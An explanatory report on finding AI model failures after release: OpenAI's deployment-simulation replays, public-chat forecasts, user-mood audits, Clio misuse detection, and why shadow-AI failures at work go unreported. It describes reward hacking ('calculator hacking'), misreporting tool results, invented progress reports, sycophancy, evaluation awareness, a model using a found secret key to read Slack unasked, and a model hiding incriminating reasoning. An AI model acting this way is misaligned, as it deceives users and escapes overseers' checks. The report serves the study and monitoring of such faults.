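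| Fault | Began | Fixed | What users could see | What tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | Excessive praise and agreement | Good results |
| Claude's routing error | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Generally worse answers | No problem |
| Claude's stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Thai or Chinese text in English answers | No problem |
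| Claude's token selection | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Erratic quality | No problem |
| Claude Code's lower effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Shallower work | Slightly worse, much faster |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition | No problem |
| Claude Code's word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code | No problem |

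The faults that lasted longest, about a month each, made answers generally worse without any obvious sign of a fault. The flattery was easy to recognise and affected all of ChatGPT, and OpenAI reversed it within days. The word limits also lasted only four days, but by then Anthropic's engineers were already investigating complaints.

A fault with a distinctive symptom is easier to detect from complaints, because hardly anyone reports such a symptom by mistake. Suppose that people normally complain about answers changing language once in a million sessions. If a fault causes this in 0.25% of sessions and 5% of the people affected report it, these complaints rise to about 125 per million. This fault is less common than the routing error was on 5 August, yet it increases complaints about its symptom more than a hundredfold, while the routing error would add 3% to complaints in general. Developers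 can spot such increases by sorting complaints by symptom, which Anthropic and OpenAI were still doing largely by hand before they turned to searching stored conversations automatically.

The method fails to detect faults that users enjoy. If flattered users complain less than others, a rise in sycophancy lowers the complaint rate, so the model appears to improve as it gets worse. In such cases, a few people have to notice the pattern and describe it in words, as some of OpenAI's testers began to do before the release.

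None of this evidence comes from shadow AI. The people who complained about Claude Code and Codex were mostly paying customers using the products openly. Most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were presumably on free accounts when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, but they too could complain without asking anyone's permission. Laurenzo could publish an analysis of thousands of work sessions under her own name. An employee with a secret account would have met the same faults, but could not have published such an analysis without revealing the account and perhaps the company's data.

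## Can past conversations predict a new model's failures before release?

Complaints can reveal a model's faults only after people have started using it. OpenAI has tried to find faults earlier by giving past conversations to unreleased models and counting what goes wrong. Half of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the fault's rate in real use. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as the previous model.

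### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI introduced the method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the technical details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

Researchers randomly sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on the researchers' list of known faults, and the researchers add any it finds. For each fault, they write fixed instructions that tell an AI grader how to recognise it. If the grader finds the fault in 20 of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After the release, the same grader examines the new model's real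 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The replay stops after one reply because the original user isn't there to answer. In early experiments, simulating longer exchanges didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four successive reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were unsafe content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as misreporting what a tool had returned.

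Like other records of personal accounts, this sample probably contains a good deal of shadow AI. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Workers who are nervous about company data may well have opted out. Because conversations with attached files are missing, the forecasts are of little use for predicting faults that appear mainly when a model reads someone's documents.

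### How close the forecasts came

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were genuine predictions, since those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the revised forecasts were still blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release.

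OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. A fault with a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. The worst forecasts were generally off by about a factor of 10, though one for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
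|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

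The simulation accurately predicted a threefold rise in tool misreporting. But it also predicted that false statements would halve and calculator hacking would almost disappear, and both became more common.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, a collection of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine kinds of unsafe content, which gave 27 cases across three releases. In 13 of them, the rate of unsafe content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted seven. Three of the test's six misses were for extremism. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so it predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the test in 16.

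The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's actual rates in six of the nine categories. But the team corrected an error in its calculations for Challenging Prompts after seeing the results, so it doesn't treat this comparison as confirmed.

The other alternative was to assume that nothing would change. Against this guess, the simulation did better in 11 categories out of 20, and its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. For an observed rate *r* and a forecast *p*, it is

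−[*r* ln *p* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and lower is better. The simulation's gain on misreported tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on false statements, and calculator hacking then tipped the average against it. An earlier calculation had put the simulation ahead, though not by a statistically significant margin. That was partly because somebody had typed GPT-5.2's rate of false statements as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change guess look worse.

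OpenAI emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about. For these, the simulation was more accurate than a guess of no change in eight cases out of 11. But the no-change guess is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 by definition, and nobody can identify these behaviours before the release.

Early warning depends on predicting large increases. Six behaviours were at least 1.6 times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2, but the simulation predicted a rise that large over GPT-5.2's real rate for only one of them, misreporting tools. Comparing simulations of both models is fairer because errors common to the two cancel out. That comparison predicted a 1.8-fold rise in hateful content, and the actual rise was 2.2-fold. The method is therefore better at showing that a behaviour is becoming more common than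 at showing how common it will be.

Some of the error came from the simulation and some from changes in what users asked. To separate the two, the team used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations. The rates should have matched those in real use, but several didn't, because the replays ran on different software from the live service. Without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the software. It also found that rates often varied more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, so even a perfect simulation's predictions would depend on which weeks the conversations came from.

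### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns in training to earn a high score without doing what the scoring was meant to reward. User complaints would be a poor way to find this fault, because a user who gets the right answer has little reason to wonder whether the model really searched.

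Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have caught the fault before GPT-5.1's release. The older conversations didn't need to contain examples of it, because it appeared when GPT-5.1 wrote new replies to the same messages. It was the only important new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. The result is encouraging but limited, because it covers a single, fairly common fault and the team obtained it in hindsight.

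The audit of real conversations found nothing new for GPT-5.4. To estimate how common an undetected fault could be, the team assumed the audit would catch any fault that appeared at least ten times in its 700,000 conversations. A fault with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would be expected to appear 20 times, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such faults, the chance of missing at least one is at most about 5%. The team could therefore rule out new faults more common than roughly 3 per 100,000, but only if the audit is as reliable as the team assumed, which one success can't establish.

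### Why a replay seldom looks like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. To see how recognisable the replays were, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation was real or a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluations.

The evaluations were recognizable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. A replay has few such clues because everything before the last reply is a real conversation, including the user's typing errors and changes of subject. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests were largely homework or users trying out the model.

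The model's own reasoning followed the same pattern. GPT-5.2's reasoning included references to a possible test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays. The rate was 26.8% in one group of tests designed to provoke scheming.

Replays of agents' work are harder to make convincing. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands on files and services that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another model simulate each command's output instead. When that model had no other help, a judge shown the real and simulated versions side by side picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of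 past commands and results, and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key in a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking.

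However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these replays, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. The comparison with the original work is inexact because several models produced it. To check whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being evaluated, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags. That is reassuring, but the check would miss any replays that Astra recognised without writing it down.

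### What the replays can't reach

OpenAI says that its experiments can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It sampled about 200,000 conversations from each of the earlier models, so a fault at that rate would appear once per sample on average. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and a single appearance would be easy to overlook.

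Researchers could replay more conversations on topics where they expect failures. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns customs forms, and the model makes a dangerous mistake in one in 10,000 of those, or one in ten million overall. Replaying 100,000 customs conversations would produce about ten mistakes, and dividing the mistake rate by 1,000 would give the overall rate, but researchers would first have to suspect that customs forms were a problem.

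Old conversations contain only what people thought worth asking the old model, so the replays leave out any new, harder work that users will bring to a better one. The four models in the test were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. The replays also test the model rather than the servers that run it, so they would probably have missed the routing error that affected Claude in 2025.

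The grader can detect several of the behaviours only if it can read the model's reasoning. For example, it can't tell a lie from a mistake unless the reasoning shows that the model knew the statement was false. Since the June paper, OpenAI has found that Astra could control what it wrote in its reasoning better than Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. A fall in the measured rate of lying could therefore mean that the model lies less or that it leaves less evidence.

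OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to adversarial testing. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) still includes the method alongside fixed evaluations and adversarial audits.

### A public substitute for private data

The company that makes a model usually holds the conversations needed to replay its use, so outsiders have to trust the company's account. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public alternative, WildChat. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and users agreed to let them publish the conversations without names.

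WildChat predicted newer models' failures better than its age would suggest. Forecasts made by replaying 100,000 of its conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given way, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying the conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although nobody had seen the fault when the conversations took place.

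Predictions are weaker for work that uses tools than these averages suggest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. For six agent-related behaviours, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all misalignment categories, which include those six, so it is safer to rely on the direction of the difference than on its size. Workers who use agents without approval would be among the people WildChat represents worst.

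Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader modestly raised the average error for the misalignment categories, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

An outside researcher could also use WildChat to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Their ranking matched an earlier one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, on 53 of the 55 pairs of models that appeared in both. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, and they had no private records from the other companies to check the results against.

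### Searching for what upset the user

An audit of real conversations can also find faults that nobody thought to list. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses an AI judge to look for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged. The judge considers whether ChatGPT did something to cause this and, if so, explains what. Another step groups the explanations to show which faults recur.

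Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows without checking or suggesting a backup, and the user reported losing everything. A test that only checked whether the macro ran would have missed this failure. In another, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

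Conversations with twice the risk of a violation are a useful place to start looking, but most violations would be in other conversations. Suppose the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, reviewers who read only the 5,000 where the mood worsened would find 100 violations and miss 950. They would also read 49 harmless conversations for every violation they found. If they read 5,000 conversations at random, they would find about 53 violations.

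The search relies on users' reactions, so it would probably miss the kind of flattery that people enjoyed in GPT-4o. It also finds some cases by luck. One flagged user had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a message begging somebody for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because it wrongly attributed the distress described in the message to the user. Sheahan reports that the judge also identified some faults that users seemed unable to notice, though it could examine only conversations in which something had already gone wrong.

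The results depend heavily on which model acts as the judge. On a test set labelled by human experts, GPT-5 caught more real faults than o3, which caught more than o1. GPT-5's severity ratings were also the best, followed by o3's and then o1's. As a check on the method, the judges identified from conversations alone that GPT-5 had a less colloquial tone than GPT-4o, a change users had already complained about on social media.

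### Misuse that classifiers had missed

Anthropic has used Clio, its tool for grouping conversations by topic, to look for misuse by people and faults in the model. For this, Tamkin and colleagues turned off the minimum group size and let a few authorised staff trace a group back to the accounts behind it.

In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged conversations one by one would have passed them all. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the free service, and removed them. Clio groups texts by meaning, so it also caught schemes whose wording varied enough to evade a search for repeated phrases.

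Clio can also check the classifiers that Anthropic uses to detect harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how worrying each conversation was from 1 to 5, then looked for groups in which these ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

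The comparison also revealed false alarms. The classifiers had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do. The ratings came from a Claude model and could be wrong. Claude may also have refused to help in some of the conversations the classifiers missed, so the figures show gaps in detection, not how much harm got through.

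Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for identifying a person who makes a single extreme request, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge.

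## Why do failures in unsanctioned use go unreported, and what brings them out?

AI companies can search stored conversations for failures that no user reported, but they can't see what happened at the user's workplace afterwards. The employer can, but it doesn't have the conversation. A failure in unsanctioned use therefore tends to come out only if the worker tells somebody, and she has several reasons not to. Most failures that become public are leaks of confidential data, which get much more attention than wrong answers because security teams look for leaks and the law sometimes requires companies to disclose them.

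### The path of one wrong summary

In an invented example of how a failure can go unreported, an insurance clerk pastes a 40-page claim file into a chatbot on her personal account and asks for a summary. The summary omits a policy exclusion, and her company pays out £8,000 it didn't owe.

The clerk may never notice the overpayment. If an auditor finds it a year later, it will look like a human oversight, because nothing in the file shows that AI wrote the summary. If the clerk spots it herself, reporting it means admitting that she didn't read the file, which is embarrassing even if many of her colleagues do the same.

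She also risks more punishment than a colleague who misread the file unaided, because reporting the mistake would mean admitting that she used a forbidden tool and gave a customer's data to an outside company. Her employer may care more about the tool and the data than about the £8,000.

Her coworkers may know that such tools are in use, but they have little reason to speak up. Healthcare Brew's *'Shadow AI' continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) reports a survey of more than 500 healthcare workers in which 17% admitted using unauthorised AI at work and another two in five had come across an unauthorised tool without using it.

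If the clerk decides to report the error, she may find that nobody is responsible for handling it. The IT helpdesk supports approved products, and the data protection officer deals with leaks. The security team may be in an awkward position because its own members use unapproved tools. *The State of Shadow AI*, a survey by the security company UpGuard, found that 88% of 500 security leaders did so.

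The only safe way for her to report the failure is to bypass her employer and press the chatbot's thumbs-down button. That might help the AI company fix the model, but submitting a conversation as feedback can allow the company's staff to read it, including the claim file, which could make the data leak worse.

Even if she tells her manager, the conversation is in her private account, and she may have deleted it. The chatbot may also produce a correct summary if asked again. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this loss of evidence "assurance erosion", in which an organisation appears to comply with its obligations but lacks the records to reconstruct what happened. AI tools often lack oversight. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* reports that customers of the software company Reco had authorised 79% of their online applications but left 80% of their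 AI tools ungoverned.

Finally, the manager can recover the £8,000 without telling anyone that a chatbot caused the error, because he has no general duty to report it.

These losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that clerks notice such errors half the time, that one in five of those who notice tells a manager that AI was involved, that one manager in four passes this on to somebody responsible for AI, and that the conversation still exists in 40% of those cases. The chance that a failure reaches someone who can investigate it is

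0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.01

or 1%. If a promise not to punish tripled the share of clerks who speak up, the chance would rise to 3%. If the company also kept every conversation, it would rise to 7.5%. No single remedy brings out most failures in this example, but each makes the others more valuable.

AI errors come to light in court because outsiders check the work. Since 2023, judges and opposing lawyers have caught hundreds of legal filings that cited cases invented by AI. The lawyers responsible had reason to keep quiet, but their opponents could read the filings, look up the cases and gain from exposing the errors. Hardly anyone has both the access and the incentive to expose errors in an internal claim summary.

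### Two leaks that became public

The best-known case is from 2023. According to *Shadow AI explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, three engineers in Samsung's semiconductor business pasted source code, meeting transcripts and chip test data into ChatGPT within a month. Canale and Soulis note that Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff after discovering the code uploads. According to Vectra AI, it later dropped the ban in favour of building its own AI system.

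Korean press reports at the time said that Samsung's semiconductor division began allowing ChatGPT less than three weeks before the leaks. If so, staff entered prohibited data into a permitted tool, which makes the case an imperfect example of shadow AI. It resembles that of the Australian operators whose staff used approved software for purposes nobody had assessed. The coverage was also entirely about the leak, and left out whether ChatGPT had correctly fixed the engineers' code, which would have been evidence about the model.

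In the second case, disclosure rules required the company to make the incident public. *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (2026) relays an account by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On 5 May 2026 Community Bank, a regional bank in Pennsylvania, detected that somebody (the firm presumes an employee) had exposed sensitive customer information by using an unauthorised AI application. The bank's parent, CB Financial Services, reported the incident to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

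Wilson Sonsini identifies Community Bank's filing as the first under Item 1.05 over shadow AI. The rule had been in force for more than two years, during which millions of people were pasting work into personal accounts. Perhaps few of the resulting leaks were material, or perhaps companies discovered few of them. One filing can't show which, but either way the rule reveals very little of what goes wrong. The rule also covers only threats to a company's systems and data. If the bank's employee had received a badly wrong answer without exposing customer information, the bank would have had nothing to file under Item 1.05.

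### What IBM counted

Most articles on shadow AI quote three figures from IBM's annual study of data breaches: one organisation in five, $670,000 and 247 days. Each has a narrower meaning than it usually appears to.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) defines shadow AI as the use of AI without employer approval or oversight. IBM's web summary, *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, describes it more narrowly, as workers downloading or using unapproved internet-based AI tools. For the research, the Ponemon Institute interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025.

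When researchers asked organisations that had already been breached whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. A random sample of companies would presumably give a lower figure than 20%. The question also asked whether shadow AI was involved, while the press release by IBM (2025) refers to breaches "due to" shadow AI. If an attacker stole files through a weak password and some of those files had also passed through a chatbot, the incident could count as involving shadow AI even though the chatbot didn't cause the breach.

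The $670,000 is the difference between average breach costs at organisations with high levels of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with low levels or none ($4.07 million), whatever caused the breach, so it doesn't measure the cost of a shadow AI breach. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, against $4.44 million for all breaches. Since they make up a fifth of the total, the other four-fifths must have averaged about $4.39 million, roughly $240,000 less. Vectra AI mixes the two comparisons by attaching the $670,000 premium to the $4.63 million figure.

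Even the $240,000 gap may not be an effect of AI. IBM also found gaps in breach costs between organisations with high and low levels of other problems, such as $740,000 for complex security systems. Sprawling, poorly monitored technology probably leads to both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches.

Vectra AI also describes the 247 days as the time to detect a shadow AI breach, but that figure combines an average of 185 days to identify the breach and 62 to contain it. The average for all breaches was 181 days to identify and 60 to contain, so shadow AI breaches took four days longer to identify. In the 2026 edition, 247 days is the average for breaches of every kind, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

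Security teams and their tools found 57% of the breaches involving shadow AI, outsiders such as researchers or police found 31%, and the attackers revealed 12% themselves. Respondents could choose only from these three options, so the results don't show how often the employee concerned came forward. The study also leaves out breaches that nobody had found by then, so 185 days underestimates how long hidden leaks last.

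Only 37% of the organisations had policies for governing AI, and 34% of those audited regularly for unsanctioned use, or about one organisation in eight overall.

A year later, the share of security incidents involving shadow AI had more than doubled to 43%, Cybersecurity Dive reports. IBM (2026) describes the new sample as 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Better oversight probably doesn't explain the rise, because the share of organisations without AI governance grew from 63% to 68%, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Shadow AI probably spread, but people who had read about it for a year may also have been more likely to recognise it in their own breaches.

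### OpenClaw, an agent anyone could inspect

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's computer and can read email, open files and run commands with their permissions. It became popular in early 2026 and had 145,000 GitHub stars within weeks, according to a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the cyber-risk company Resilience.

A star is a bookmark, so this number doesn't show how many people installed OpenClaw, let alone on a work computer. None of the Australian infrastructure operators reported an unapproved agent, even though they gave their interviews while interest in OpenClaw was rising rapidly. But an agent that uses its owner's login would be easy to miss.

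Outsiders quickly found faults in the OpenClaw agent. Cisco's researchers tested the top-ranked extension in OpenClaw's public library and found that it secretly sent data to an attacker's server. Within weeks of the agent becoming popular, people had uploaded at least 230 malicious extensions. The security company Kaspersky found 512 vulnerabilities in a single audit, eight of them critical. China banned the agent from government systems.

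A period of weeks is much shorter than the 185 days that organisations took to identify a breach involving shadow AI, but the two figures measure different things. An auditor can find a weakness in published code before anyone exploits it, whereas IBM's figure counts the days from a breach until somebody notices it. A fairer comparison would look at breaches through OpenClaw at companies that knew their staff used it and at companies that didn't, but nobody seems to have collected that data.

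Users played a small part in these discoveries. People had downloaded the malicious extension thousands of times before a Cisco test showed what it did. The discoveries were possible because OpenClaw's code and extensions were public, so specialists who wanted credit for finding faults could look for them.

A worker who secretly ran OpenClaw could read the same warnings as everyone else, but her employer couldn't act on them because it didn't know which laptops to check. Public scrutiny also wouldn't reveal faults specific to one workplace, such as an agent misreading a company's own stock database, so those would come out only if the worker reported them.

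### Who has to report what

The main public collections of AI failures rely on voluntary reports and the press. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone but consists largely of cases that journalists have covered. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news stories. A failure that an employee hides is unlikely to reach either collection.

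Legal duties to report fall on companies, mostly those that make AI. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Organisations that use a high-risk system must report any serious incident they identify to the provider and the authorities. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

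The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation using an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. It doesn't specify who the deployer is when an employee uses a private account against the rules. An employer could argue that it had no authority over the use. The exemption for personal use doesn't obviously protect the employee, because she is working, but she is hardly the sort of deployer its drafters had in mind. Who counts as the deployer matters only if she used the chatbot for a purpose the Act treats as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. Summarising an insurance claim would not normally qualify.

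California's SB 53 requires companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model or its developers lose control of it, and harm from risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can also submit reports. The law's whistleblower protections cover only developers' employees who work on such risks, so they wouldn't protect an insurance clerk who reported an AI failure.

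| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Would it cover an employee's unapproved use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, and deployers that identify an incident | Death, serious harm or disruption, breaches of fundamental rights | Only for a high-risk purpose, and it is unclear whether the employer is a deployer |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | The model's developer | Serious incidents | Only if the developer learns of one |
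| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Critical safety incidents | Almost never |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach likely to put people at risk | Often, if she pasted in personal data |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies | A material cybersecurity incident | Yes, as at CB Financial |

Under the GDPR, an organisation has 72 hours to notify the authorities once it knows of a data breach. The clerk's employer might therefore have to report that she pasted in a customer's file, but not that the summary was wrong. The error would be more useful to anyone trying to learn about the model, but a company could follow the law carefully without reporting it.

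### Approved tools and the 89% figure

Supplying an approved tool should help with several of the losses. Workers can report a failure without admitting they used a forbidden tool, and the employer can keep the conversations. People who recommend this remedy often cite a finding that unauthorised use falls by 89% once staff have approved tools.

Vectra AI gives the 89% figure three times. It first appears as the result of one healthcare system's intervention, which also saved 32 minutes per clinician per day. Elsewhere, Vectra AI attributes the reduction to healthcare organisations in general, and in a third place it presents the figure as a rule for all employers, credited to "Healthcare Brew, 2026". Vectra AI doesn't say which Healthcare Brew story it means, and the site's February 2026 story on shadow AI doesn't contain the figure. TechRadar also attributes the 89% to a single healthcare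 system, but one that had replaced a ban. In *Shadow AI Is Not a Policy Problem, It Is a Strategy Signal*, del Águila credits it to Microsoft research published at RSAC, a security conference, in 2026, and concludes that nearly all shadow AI is a substitute for missing tools.

None of the three names the healthcare system or explains how the fall was measured. The fall may be real, but it isn't a sound basis for predicting what will happen elsewhere.

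Better-documented figures suggest a smaller effect. TechTarget reports that in data from the security company Netskope, the use of personal AI applications in healthcare fell from 82% to 32% in a year, a relative fall of 61%, while the use of tools managed by the organisation rose from 12% to 56%. The share of people switching between personal and managed accounts rose from 5% to 10%, so some workers added the approved tool without giving up their own. Netskope can analyse only activity that passes through its platform, so a clinician who moved to her own phone would appear to have stopped.

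The same problem affects Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%*, a vendor's account of one unnamed customer. Prompts to unapproved tools fell from 446 to 32 in 30 days, but the customer blocked those tools at the same time as it steered staff to Microsoft Copilot. Because of this, and because a browser extension counted the prompts, the result doesn't show how much of the fall came from the block, from staff moving to Copilot, or from staff switching devices.

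Jessica Lamb, a McKinsey partner, told Healthcare Brew that shadow AI had become much less of a problem because most organisations now offered an approved model with clear rules. Netskope's figures support this for healthcare, but the rise in IBM's figure suggests that it isn't true everywhere. Even with an approved tool, the clerk would still be embarrassed to admit that she hadn't read the file.

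### Amnesty and no-blame reporting

Employers can also remove the fear of punishment. Digital Health Insights' *Shadow AI* (2026) proposes an amnesty period for healthcare staff who have been using unapproved tools. The idea is sensible, but no published results seem to show how many people come forward. Because failures continue after an amnesty ends, it is better suited to finding out which tools people use than what goes wrong with them.

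Aviation has a permanent system for pilots to report mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

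Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, pilots, controllers and others send NASA reports of what went wrong. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then issue alerts and publish the reports in a database. If the reporter broke a rule, the FAA may still record the violation but normally waives the penalty if the report was made within ten days.

Two features would transfer well to AI. The people who collect the reports have no power to punish, and a report from one company can warn all the others. A customs clerk's report that a model misreads a particular form would help every importer. An industry association could collect such reports.

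The main obstacle is that the waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations. It protects a pilot who misheard an altitude but not one who knowingly ignored it. An employee who uses a chatbot despite a ban has broken the rule on purpose, even if she didn't expect the model's mistake. An employer copying the aviation system would have to go further than the FAA and forgive the unapproved use itself, at least when the worker reports a failure. Some managers would see that as rewarding rule-breaking. They could limit the protection to use that didn't expose customers' data, but the most worrying cases would then stay hidden.

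A reporting system may collect few of the failures it is meant to record. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital incident systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed patients. Staff often hadn't recognised the missed events as something to report. Similarly, a clerk who fixes a chatbot's bad summary might think of the correction as part of using the tool. A reporting scheme for AI would therefore need to give examples of what to report, such as an invented figure, a missing clause or a file changed without permission.

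### Software that looks for agents

The last remedy detects unapproved use without relying on anyone to admit it. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows computers every hour for unapproved AI agents. It reads local settings and activity but not the content of anyone's work. When it finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

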